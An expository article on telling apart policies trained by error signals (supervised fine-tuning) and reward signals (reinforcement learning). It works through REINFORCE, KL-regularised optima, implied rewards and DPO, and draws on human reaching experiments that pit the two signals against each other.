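# Identifying whether error or reward signals shaped a trained AI policy

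## Error signals, reward signals and the question of which one shaped a policy

A policy is a rule for turning situations into actions. In machine learning, a policy π usually assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible action y in a situation x, which is how *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines it. A chess program has a policy over moves, and a language model has one over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training changes a policy through two basic forms of feedback on its outputs. An error signal contains a target, or the signed difference between the output and a target. A reward signal is a single number that rates the output without specifying what would have been better. Researchers who build a policy know which signal they chose. It is harder to infer the signal from a fully or partly trained policy.

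Suppose two people are learning to throw darts at a board they cannot see. After a throw, one learner's coach says "4 cm too far left". This is an error signal, because it tells the learner which way to adjust and roughly how far. The other learner's coach gives a reward signal by saying "miss", and that learner has to try other throws to find out which ones succeed. "4 cm off" would also be a reward signal, since the dart could have landed anywhere on a circle around the target. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) makes the same distinction in noting that a score can be the size of an error but lacks the directional information of an error vector. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich) gives the example of someone walking around in search of a phone signal. Each reading rates the spot where the person is standing but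 doesn't show which way to go.

Two policies that act alike in familiar cases may act differently in new ones, and knowing which signal shaped each could help predict where. An auditor who receives a model without its training records may want to know whether someone trained it to maximize a score, and which score. In neuroscience, answering the same question helps test theories of the brain. *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* (2022) links error-based learning to cells in the cerebellum, while *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) examines whether recorded neural activity could reveal which kind of learning rule the brain is using.

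### The two updates

Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy, which in a neural network are its weights. Learning from an error signal starts with a loss L, a measure of the distance between the output f(x) and the target y*. The learner then takes a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(y*, f(x))

Here α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. For the dart thrower θ can simply be the aim. If the loss is half the squared distance from the bullseye, a dart 4 cm to the left gives a slope of −4, and a step size of 0.5 moves the aim 2 cm to the right. When the policy deals in probabilities, the usual loss is −log π(y*|x), and the update becomes

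θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(y*|x)

which makes the target answer more probable.

Without a target there is no y* to put into that formula. The learner has to draw an action y from its own policy, receive a reward r, and adjust the probability of what it did:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

This is the simplest form of the policy gradient, the REINFORCE rule. Williams (1992) introduced it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The baseline b is often a running average of past rewards, so actions that earn more reward than usual become more likely and those that earn less become less likely. Williams proved that when all weights share the step size α, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward.

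That guarantee holds only on average, so a single step can go the wrong way. Suppose the second dart thrower hits three times in ten, so that b = 0.3. On one throw, the thrower feels the arm stray 1 cm to the right of the intended aim, but the dart still lands 4 cm left of the bullseye. The coach says "miss", so r − b is −0.3. The rule makes throws like this one less likely and shifts the aim to the left, away from the bullseye. Over many throws, the ones that stray right will hit more often than the ones that stray left, so the aim will drift right. This requires many throws with some scatter, because a thrower whose arm never strayed would have nothing to compare.

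Williams's smallest example, a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, allows a direct comparison of the two rules. Let x be the input on one of the unit's connections. With a target y* and the logarithmic loss above, the weight on that connection changes by α(y* − p)x. With a reward r, it changes by α(r − b)(y − p)x. Suppose p is 0.2, the correct output is 1, and a correct output receives a reward of 1 with no baseline. The error rule changes the weight by 0.8αx on every trial. Under the reward rule, the unit outputs 0 on four trials in five and receives no reward, so the weight doesn't change. On the fifth, the weight changes by 0.8αx. The average change is therefore 0.16αx, in the same direction but a fifth as large. Having only two possible outputs helps the reward rule, because if one is wrong, the other must be right. A language model chooses among tens of thousands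 of tokens, so learning that one is wrong eliminates only that token.

### Credit, data and distance

Both rules have to solve credit assignment, which means working out how each weight should change to improve the output. In the simulations of *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, the supervised rule sends the error back to the inner layer through a matrix that approximates each inner unit's effect on the output. Artificial networks usually compute this effect exactly, by backpropagation. Williams's network can learn from far less information. It broadcasts one number, r, to every unit, and each unit combines r with a record of its own random variation. Modern training by reward mixes the two approaches. Backpropagation computes ∇ log π(y|x) for every weight, and the score only multiplies the result. Training a language model by reward therefore uses information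 about how the weights affect the output, but not about which output would have been better.

If a thousand-token answer is scored only at the end, the score also doesn't show which token spoiled it. Barto describes a common remedy, a second component called a critic that learns to predict future reward and so provides a provisional score at each step.

The two signals also tend to come with different data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write both objectives for language models as averages over answers y. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of given answers, minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over a fixed collection of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning (RL) maximises the average reward over answers the model itself produces, which are called on-policy data. A model that has only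 copied other people's answers can drift into situations the demonstrations never covered once it writes its own, and its mistakes then compound. But this pairing of signal and data is customary, not necessary. The thrower who hears "4 cm too far left" is learning from an error signal on their own throws. A difference between an SFT model and an RL model may therefore come from the data alone.

RL on language models usually includes a leash. The trainer keeps a copy of the model as it stood before the stage began, the reference model π₀, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from it. Jiang and colleagues give the combined objective as expected reward minus β KL(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

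KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when the two agree. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units; measured in the other direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. The penalty compares the policy with a known standard, which makes it more like an error signal than a score. An RL run with a large β is therefore not a pure case of learning from reward.

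Reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, is the term most likely to mislead, because it has a sign and "error" in its name. The thrower who hits three times in ten has a reward prediction error of +0.7 after a hit and −0.3 after a miss. The sign only separates better than expected from worse than expected, and subtracting an expectation from a score adds no information about whether a throw went left or right. In the REINFORCE rule, reward prediction error is the factor r − b when b is the expected reward. It belongs to learning from reward, and studies of movement treat it that way. *Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback* contrasts it with the sensory prediction error, the gap between where a hand was expected to be and where it was seen, which does have a direction. For the critic, which predicts reward, the reward prediction error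 is an error signal, because the reward received is the target. A system with a critic thus contains a predictor that learns from error and a policy that learns from reward.

### What "shaped by" can mean

The statement that a reward signal shaped a policy may be about the objective the policy fits, the form of feedback it received, or what caused it to change, and it can be true in one of these senses but false in another.

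The objective is the quantity on which the policy does well. One dart player may keep the average miss small while another gets as many hits as possible, and the two may aim at different spots. Barto and Dietterich's argument shows why we can't infer the type of feedback from the objective. Anyone can turn a task with targets into a task with scores by defining the reward so that smaller losses give higher rewards. A learner that receives only scores can therefore end up minimising average error. The reverse conversion does not work in general, because it would require the gap between the reward obtained and the best reward available, and a learner who could compute that gap would already know the best action.

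The form of feedback is whether the learner received a direction or a score. Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, varied it directly. People made quick reaching movements with their hand hidden while the experimenters slowly rotated the path of a cursor, up to 8°, so that hitting the target required a compensating change in the reach. One group of seven saw the cursor throughout. Another group of seven saw no cursor and only saw the target explode when they succeeded. By the end, the two groups had changed their reaches by 7.63° and 7.49°, a difference well within chance. Nobody could tell from those two averages alone which group had which feedback, although the reward group's reaches were more variable.

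The cause is harder to establish, because learners often receive both signals. People who saw the cursor also saw the explosions. To separate the two contributions, Izawa and Shadmehr fitted a model in which the final reach is the sum of a part learned from sensory error and a part learned from reward. For people who saw the full cursor, the error part was 7.82° and the reward part was 0.26°. For a group that saw the cursor only for a fifth of a second, at the end of the movement, the parts were 4.53° and 3.33°. Both groups received both signals, but the share learned from each appears to have differed greatly between them. The figures depend on the assumption that the two parts add. People with the full cursor also succeeded on more than 95% of trials, so they had few surprises in reward to learn from.

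At least in people, controlling which feedback learners receive does not always control which signal they learn from. *Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations* (Nardi, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies billiards in virtual reality, where the researchers can hide the path of the ball or the outcome of the shot. In their earlier work, a sudden rotation of the ball's path produced reward-like learning even in players who never saw whether the shot went in. Their explanation is that correcting a large error is rewarding in itself. When they introduced the rotation gradually, in steps of 0.2°, learning differed more clearly between the two feedback conditions.

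An artificial network has no such private source of satisfaction unless someone builds one in, and its update rule is written in code. But when a training run combines several terms, such as a loss on demonstrations, a reward and a KL penalty, it can still be unclear which one shaped the policy. Claims about the policy's objective, the feedback it received and the signal that shaped it each need different evidence. A finished policy's choices are mostly evidence about its objective. Training records, where they exist, establish what feedback it received. Identifying the signal that shaped it requires an intervention, such as an ablation, which repeats the training with one signal removed, or training matched models from the same start on the same task, one with each signal.

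### Where language-model training falls

Sorted by form of feedback, the common stages of language-model training look like this.

| Stage | Who writes the text the model learns from | Feedback | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, in books, code and web pages | The token that actually comes next | Error |
| SFT | Human experts or another model | A complete target answer | Error |
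| Distillation | A teacher model, usually larger | The teacher's answers or its token probabilities | Error |
| RL from human preferences | The model itself | A score from a second model that predicts human preferences | Reward |
| RL with checkable answers | The model itself | A score from a check, such as a correct final result | Reward |
| Direct preference optimisation | Usually other models or an earlier version | Which of two answers a judge preferred | In between |
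| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's probabilities for each token | In between |

In RL with checkable answers, the baseline often comes from the model's other attempts at the same question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the methods that Jiang and colleagues survey, the model answers each question several times, and each answer is scored against the group average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer scores +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25 before rescaling. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, though it would have learned something from a target answer.

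Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against the reference model. As in SFT, the model moves towards a definite text, and in the standard version it samples nothing during training. But the judge chose that text only by comparing the scores of two answers, so it may still be a bad answer.

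On-policy distillation has the opposite mixture. The student model writes its own answer, as in RL, and the teacher supplies a probability for every token the student could have chosen at each point. These probabilities are an error signal by the definition used for the dart throwers, and they carry a lot of information. The method still falls between error and reward signals because the student generates the training data, and because some implementations reduce the teacher's probabilities to a score for each token the student chose and use that score in a policy gradient.

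Few language models have been trained with only one of the signals in the table. Jiang and colleagues report that SFT usually comes before RL, and that a growing number of methods run both at once. They also show that SFT can be written as a special case of RL, with a suitably weighted reward for reproducing the target answer. Reward can also shape a model indirectly through an error signal, when the model is distilled from a teacher that learned from reward.

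## What a finished policy can reveal in theory

Without training records, an auditor cannot always tell whether a policy was trained on target answers or on scores, even with access to the exact probability the policy gives to every answer. Few auditors get that much access. Under some idealised conditions, the two kinds of training produce exactly the same probabilities, so no test of the policy's behaviour can separate them. A difference can appear only where one of these conditions fails.

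### Training on one's own successes

Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward J is then simply p, the policy's probability of answering correctly. Averaged over the policy's answers to a prompt x, the REINFORCE update follows the gradient

∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

Wrong answers drop out of the sum because their reward is 0. Each correct answer stays in with its probability π(y|x), and these probabilities add up to p. Dividing them by p gives π⁺, the distribution of the policy's correct answers, so that

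∇J = p Σ π⁺(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x)

The sum on the right is the SFT update on answers sampled from the model and filtered to keep only the correct ones. RL therefore pushes the weights in the same direction as SFT on the model's own successes, but its step is p times as large. The unit in Williams's example succeeded one time in five, so its average reward update was a fifth the size of its error update.

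Adding a baseline b reduces the noise in individual steps but does not change the average gradient. Subtracting b from every reward subtracts b Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) from that average, and the sum is always zero because probabilities must add up to one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact to show that a method can sample from the model at every step and still be SFT on average. In this method, a variant of self-play fine-tuning, each step raises the probability of a demonstration and lowers that of an answer the model has just written. The lowering has the same weight for every sampled answer, so its average effect is zero and only the SFT update remains.

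p varies across prompts. If someone samples the same number of answers to each prompt and pools the correct ones, easier prompts supply more examples, in proportion to p, and the two updates still have the same direction. If they instead keep one correct answer per prompt, hard prompts get more weight than they would under RL.

The match holds for one step at a time. After the step the model has changed, and so have the answers it would give. An RL run samples new ones, while SFT on a fixed dataset goes on copying the old ones. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this costs. They write the expected reward as an average over answers from the reference model π₀:

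J = Σ π₀(y) r(y) · π(y)/π₀(y)

For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. If we apply this to the ratio π/π₀ in the expected reward and drop the terms that training cannot change, we get Σ π₀(y) r(y) log π(y), which for a reward of 0 or 1 is the SFT objective on the filtered answers. SFT on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact at the start, when the ratio is 1, and loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the reference model is right a quarter of the time, the bound starts at the true value of 0.25. It rises to 0.42 when the policy is right half the time, and to only 0.60 when the policy is always right.

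A loose bound need not lead to a different policy. In this example, both objectives are highest when the model is always correct. They favor different policies when success is partly luck. Qin and Springenberg describe a choice between two levers, where the left pays out half the time and the right always pays out. If the reference policy pulls each equally often, half the left pulls and all the right pulls succeed on average, so the filtered data contain one left pull for every two right pulls. SFT copies those proportions and pulls the left lever a third of the time, for an expected reward of 0.83, whereas the policy with the highest reward always pulls the right lever.

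Repeating the procedure removes the difference. If the new policy pulls the levers and someone again keeps only the successes for training, the odds of left to right become 1 to 4, then 1 to 8, moving towards the best policy, even though every round is ordinary SFT. Qin and Springenberg approach the same result without new samples by multiplying each example's loss by q(y)/π₀(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. This gives more weight to answers that the policy has come to favour, and as q approaches the current policy, the bound approaches J. They limit the weights so that a few examples don't dominate, which leaves some gap between the bound and J. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, their weighted version scored 66.7% and beat plain SFT on the same data.

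Filtering also discards the wrong answers, which removes any pressure on the policy to avoid them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that without negative examples, a policy has an incentive to stay near its training data, which limits its progress until someone samples from the model again.

For demonstrations that come from somebody else, Jiang and colleagues write SFT as a special case of RL with an unusual reward, which is 1/π(y|x) for the demonstrated answer and 0 for every other. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time would get a reward of 100, and one that it gives half the time would get 2. Rare answers come up less often but get proportionally larger rewards, so each demonstration has equal influence. An ordinary reward doesn't depend on how probable the model's answer was, so this equivalence concerns the formulas more than any training run that someone would set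 up with a reward. Dynamic fine-tuning, a recent variant of SFT, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's probability, which cancels the inflated reward for rare tokens. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives a tighter bound on the RL objective than standard SFT, although the method is unstable on some tasks. Methods therefore range from copying to reward maximisation, and the label "SFT" on a training record doesn't specify where in that range a model falls.

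### The reward implied by any policy

Once RL includes a KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. The objective is the expected reward minus β KL(π‖π₀). Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the logarithms shows that the objective equals

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the value is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. The best policy's probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of that output's reward over β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

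Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of which only A is correct, and let β be 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | log(policy/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.161 | −0.620 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 | −0.620 |

Suppose someone who doesn't know about these rewards collects 1,000 demonstrations, of which 731 give answer A, 161 give B and 108 give C. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so SFT run to completion produces the same policy. The match need not be a coincidence, since such data would arise if someone sampled from the reference model and repeated each correct answer about 2.7 times as often as each wrong one. The auditor could not tell the two finished models apart by querying them.

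The formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Adding log Z (0.620) to the logarithms in the last column of the table gives the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the auditor doesn't know Z, they can still recover the differences between rewards, because Z is the same for all answers to a prompt.

Any policy π that gives some probability to the same answers as the reference model π₀ is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward β log(π/π₀), with the normalizing constant Z equal to 1. This is true whether the policy came from RL, SFT or randomly set weights. An auditor can therefore always find a reward for which such a policy is optimal, so finding one is no evidence that anybody trained the policy with a reward.

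*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this identity. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of human judgements, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With a difference of 2, the judge picks the higher-reward answer about 88% of the time. Since both answers belong to the same prompt, β log Z cancels, and β log(π/π₀) can replace the reward. The trainer can then fit the policy to the judges' choices without building a separate reward model.

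The two-lever example fits the same formula. After n rounds of filtering, the probability of each lever is its reference probability times its success rate to the power n, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum of KL-penalised RL with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward and β = 1/n. Three rounds of SFT therefore give the same policy as RL with this reward and β = 1/3, trained to its optimum. More rounds correspond to a weaker KL penalty.

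### Many rewards for one policy

An auditor who knows that a model learned from reward may still be unable to tell which reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward from behaviour, has faced this problem from the start. Ng and Russell (2000) observed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Researchers have to add assumptions to select a more informative reward.

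The remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of policy the auditor has. If the policy always gives answer A, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 explain it, but so do 1, 0.99 and −50. The softer policy in the table contains more information, because its probabilities determine the differences between rewards once the reference model and β are known. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined, because doubling β and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

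Policies that act over several steps add another kind of ambiguity. For example, a scorer could give a three-token answer 1 point at the end, or 0.6 points after the first token, 0.1 after the second and 0.3 after the third. As long as every complete answer keeps the same total, the best policy stays the same, so the finished model doesn't show when its rewards arrived. This is an example of potential shaping, in which a scorer adds a bonus for reaching some state and takes it back later. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward are undetectable in different kinds of data. A policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value narrows the possibilities further than one that always chooses the best action, but even perfect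 knowledge of the first kind of policy leaves potential shaping undetermined.

All of this assumes that the policy is good at getting what its reward specifies, and the problem gets worse without that assumption. A player whose darts keep landing 4 cm to the left of the bullseye may be bad at hitting the bullseye or good at hitting a spot 4 cm to its left. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, describe a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The same behaviour can come from a planner that maximises a reward, one that minimises the negative of that reward, or one that ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, they argue, because some of these absurd pairings are about as simple as the sensible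 one.

For the three-answer policy, the fixed list would be the set of 1,000 demonstrations. "It maximises a reward" and "it copies some data" are two decompositions of the same policy. Choosing between them requires information beyond the policy itself, such as knowledge of how people usually train models or a copy of the reference model.

### A score that acquires a direction

A learner can sometimes work out which way to adjust its actions, even though a score alone doesn't give a direction. Suppose a dart thrower's score is minus the squared distance from the bullseye in centimetres, so a dart 4 cm to either side scores −16. If the thrower also sees that the dart landed on the left and knows the scoring rule, they can work out that the score would rise by about 8 points for each centimetre further right. If they have learned from experience that shifting their aim 1 cm to the right moves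 the dart 1 cm to the right, they can multiply the two slopes and conclude that they should aim further right.

Garibbo, Aitchison and Costa, in *Integrating Reward- and Error- Based Learning via Action Gradients*, propose that the brain does something like this. Their account compares both kinds of learning by the action gradient, an estimate of how a small change in the action would change the score. For learning from error it is

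(dr/dy) · (dy/da)

where a is the action, y its sensory outcome and r the score. The factor dy/da comes from a learned model of how actions affect outcomes, which they place in the cerebellum. For learning from reward the action gradient is δ(a − μ), as in the REINFORCE rule, where δ is the reward prediction error and μ is the average action. If the learner gets only success or failure and no sight of the outcome, the product of slopes is unavailable and δ(a − μ) is all that remains.

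Whether feedback acts as an error or a reward therefore depends partly on what the learner does with it. An engineer could give a robot only scores, and the robot could still learn from a directional signal if it had a differentiable model of its surroundings and passed the slope of the score back through that model. The training record would list a reward, but the weight update would have the form of an error signal.

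Garibbo and colleagues also let the two signals mix. Their learner weights the action gradient from error by w and the one from reward by 1 − w, then uses the sum to update one shared policy. Earlier theories often assumed separate policies for reward and error, which might let their effects be told apart. In a shared policy, both contributions change the same parameters, and they can't be recovered from their sum alone. When Garibbo and colleagues simulated the reaching experiment of Izawa and Shadmehr, they used w = 1 for people who saw the cursor throughout, w = 0 for people who saw only whether they had succeeded, and w = 0.4 for those who saw the cursor briefly at the end. The model adapted fully to the 8° rotation in all three cases, so its average action doesn't reveal the mixture. The variability of its reaches gives some information, because the gradient from reward is noisier. However,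 this result comes from simulated learners whose noise depends on a particular update rule, and an engineer who reduced the noise in the updates would also make the variability less informative.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proofs above assume complete training, full exploration and data that both learners could have had. Real training runs do not fully meet any of these conditions.

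Two runs that would converge to the same policy can differ if they stop early. RL's average step is proportional to p, the model's chance of success, so a model that starts at 1% initially moves a hundredth as far per step as it would under SFT on its own correct answers. Many common optimisers rescale the steps, which hides part of this difference. Without a KL penalty, a reward of 0 or 1 does not single out one best policy, because any split of probability among correct answers earns the full reward. The final policy then depends on the run's starting point, chance and when it stops. SFT on a fixed dataset has one best distribution over answers, which matches the frequencies in the data.

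Exploration matters most for answers that the model almost never gives. Suppose the reference model gives the only correct answer once in 10,000 attempts. An RL run that samples eight answers per question would sample it about once in 1,250 visits to that question, whereas someone preparing SFT data can write it in directly. If a finished policy reliably gives an answer that the reference model hardly ever gave, that is some evidence of outside targets, but not proof, because an RL run that is long or gives partial credit for near misses can gradually make a rare answer more likely.

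An auditor who has the reference model and knows β can test this more strictly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the probability of answer C could rise from 0.2 to at most 0.40, even if C were the only answer rewarded. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.9 therefore cannot be optimal for that RL problem with any rewards in that range. The test weakens quickly as β falls, and with β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of about 22,000.

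Comparing the trained policy with the reference model also shows what training did not change. In the table, B and C stand in a ratio of 3 to 2 both before and after training, because they earned equal rewards. A person writing demonstrations would reproduce that ratio only by accident. An auditor who found such preserved ratios across thousands of prompts would have good reason to think that somebody had sampled the model's own answers and selected among them by score. The auditor still could not tell whether the selection happened inside an RL algorithm or in a script that filtered data for SFT.

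Even this becomes unreliable without the reference model. If the auditor guesses that the reference model gave each answer a probability of one third, the implied reward for B is 0.41 points higher than for C, though both earned zero reward. The auditor would wrongly attribute to the reward a preference that came from earlier training. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help because they show how the policy changed as well as where it ended up. If a learner assigns credit imperfectly, its updates may be consistently biased, and researchers can look for that bias while the model is still learning.

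### Why RL can still do better

Swamy and colleagues ask why developers training a policy on human preferences so often take the longer of two routes if both can lead to the same policy. The shorter route fits the policy directly to the judges' comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). The longer route first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy on its own answers using the reward model's scores. This adds no information about what people want, because the reward model is based only on the comparisons and sampling from the policy produces no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes have the same optimal policies if training is exact and the set of possible reward models matches the set of possible policies.

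The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* came out differently. They used Pythia language models trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against human-written ones. The paper's later version reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model won 26.2% of these comparisons after SFT and 49.7% after offline DPO on human preferences. For online DPO, the SFT model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The resulting model won 56.1%, with the same starting point and number of training steps as the offline model. An online round on top of the offline DPO model raised its win rate to 59.3%, while a second pass over the original preferences raised it only to 52.2%.

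Both routes used the DPO loss, so the advantage cannot come from a policy gradient. The routes differed in where the answers came from and what ranked them. A gap that an auditor finds between "RL" and "non-RL" models may therefore reflect the data and the reward model more than the form of the update.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Regularisation towards the reference model was the same on both routes, so it could not account for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of training examples with extra prompts barely improved the online model, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. They failed to refute the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a learner can work out what counts as success by seeing that some routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are ranked above everything else,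 but to learn the policy directly it needs to see which way to turn at every junction. With limited data, a learner may find a simple, accurate reward model more easily than an accurate policy, and RL then turns that reward model into a policy.

This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than producing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and an online round after DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second used ROUGE-L, a score that counts words shared with a hidden reference summary. Checking a summary here requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. The prediction held in both tests, but all the experiments concern summarisation with fairly small models, and in the two-word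 test GPT-4o both ranked the training pairs and judged the results.

If this explanation is right, the simplicity of a policy's implied reward gives the auditor evidence that the identities on the previous pages did not. Every policy has an implied reward, which can be found by taking a logarithm, but it is usually as complicated as the policy. Going from a reward to a policy requires solving an RL problem, and RL on a simple reward model can only reach policies that are optimal for simple rewards. A finished policy whose implied reward reduced to something like "correct or not" would therefore fit RL better than SFT on arbitrary demonstrations, though SFT on answers filtered by the same check could also produce it. This evidence should weaken as data accumulate, since Swamy and colleagues expect the online route to lose its advantage once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy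 directly.

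## Tasks in which error and reward call for different actions

In the rotation task of Izawa and Shadmehr, the same reach removed the error and earned the reward, so people's average reach didn't reveal which signal they had learned from. Many tasks have this problem, because an action with no error usually earns the highest reward too. To identify the signal from behaviour, an experimenter has to change the task so that the action with the least error no longer earns the most reward. Researchers who study human movement have developed several ways to do this, and some also work for artificial learners.

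### A cursor with skewed noise

The signals can disagree when no single action removes the error every time. Suppose a learner moves a cursor to a target, and on each attempt an experimenter secretly shifts the cursor to the right by 0, 10 or 20 mm, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner can't predict the next shift, so it has to choose one correction to the left and use it every time. With a correction of m millimetres, the expected squared error is

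0.6 m² + 0.3 (10 − m)² + 0.1 (20 − m)² = (m − 5)² + 45

Suppose a cursor is shifted to the right by 0 mm on 60% of trials, 10 mm on 30% and 20 mm on 10%, and a learner corrects for this by aiming m mm to the left of the target's centre. The mean squared error is lowest at m = 5, the mean shift, where it is 45 mm², compared with 70 mm² with no correction. But if the target extends only 2 mm to either side of its centre, a 5 mm correction always misses, because the cursor lands 5 mm to the left, 5 mm to the right or 15 mm to the right. With no correction, the cursor hits the target 60% of the time. A learner that minimises squared error should therefore settle at the mean shift, and one that maximises hits should settle at the mode, the most common shift.

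A learner that minimises absolute error instead of squared error should settle at the median of the shifts, which in this example is also 0. The average miss is 5 mm with no correction and 6 mm with a correction of 5 mm. To tell the three learners apart, the experimenter needs shifts whose mean, median and mode all differ.

The learner must also be able to find the best correction. Suppose a reward learner starts with a correction of 10 mm and its movements scatter by about 1 mm. It hits the target nearly 30% of the time, and it almost never strays far enough to discover that not correcting at all would hit twice as often. An observer might wrongly conclude that this learner wasn't trying to maximise hits, when it only explored too little. More scatter would help it explore, but would also blur the shifts together, which moves the best correction for hits closer to the mean.

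### What people do when the signals conflict

Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) ran this kind of test on people in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*. In their first experiment, 30 people, split into three groups of ten, each made 2,000 reaches towards a target 5 mm wide with their arm hidden from view. The cursor disappeared at the start of each reach and shifted sideways. For two of the groups, the shift was 0 mm on 42.8% of trials, and each of six larger shifts, up to 30 mm, occurred on 9.5%. The mode was 0 mm, the median 5 mm and the mean 10 mm. The third group had the same distribution flipped around its mean, which put the mode at 20 mm, so that a general tendency to reach to one side could not be mistaken for a result.

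Halfway through the reach, the cursor reappeared for a tenth of a second as a single dot or a cloud of dots, or it stayed hidden. The less clearly people saw it, the more they had to rely on what they had learned about the shifts in general. When it stayed hidden, they could only apply one overall correction. On trials with a single dot, all groups also saw where the cursor ended up, and one of the groups with a mode of 0 also received a reward for hitting the target. When a person in that group hit it on these trials, the target doubled in size, a pleasant sound played and the person earned 2 Canadian cents.

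All three groups corrected by about 10 mm, the mean, and did not differ from one another (F(2,27) = 0.045, p = 0.956), although Cashaback and colleagues had expected the group with rewards to move towards the mode when the cursor stayed hidden. If the arm had no scatter, this correction would hit the target on fewer than one in ten of those trials, compared with 43% for no correction in the groups whose mode was 0. The researchers also fitted a loss of the form |error|^α to each person's reaches. The fitted α averaged 1.99, where 1 corresponds to absolute error and 2 to squared error.

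This is weaker evidence against an influence of reward than it may seem, because the rewards never directly favoured the mode. People received rewards only on trials where they had seen the single dot, and on those trials they could correct for that particular shift, which both reduced the error and earned the reward.

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving all feedback once, at the end of the reach. Ninety people made 500 reaches each. Thirty saw a dot where the cursor had crossed the line of the target, 30 learned only whether they had hit the target, and 30 received both signals. The cursor shifted by 14 mm to one side on 60% of trials, by 14 mm to the other side on 20%, and not at all on the remaining 20%. Cashaback and colleagues chose this spacing to match the natural scatter of reaches in a pilot study, so that people who received only rewards would come across the places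 where a reach could succeed. With that much scatter, the correction that minimised squared error was 5.4 mm and the one that maximised hits was 10.7 mm.

Over the last 400 reaches, the error group's average correction did not differ significantly from 5.4 mm (p = 0.795). The reward group corrected by more, with a confidence interval of 7.1 to 10.8 mm, which excludes 5.4 mm and barely includes 10.7 mm (p = 0.081). People who received both signals behaved like the error group (p = 0.922) and unlike the reward group (p = 0.004), although this cost them money.

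The theory fits the group averages better than it fits individuals. The correction that produces the most hits depends on how much a person's arm movements vary, but within the reward group, this variability explained almost none of the differences in correction (R² = 0.003). An auditor often has only one learner to examine, and a test that separates groups of 30 people could easily misclassify a single learner.

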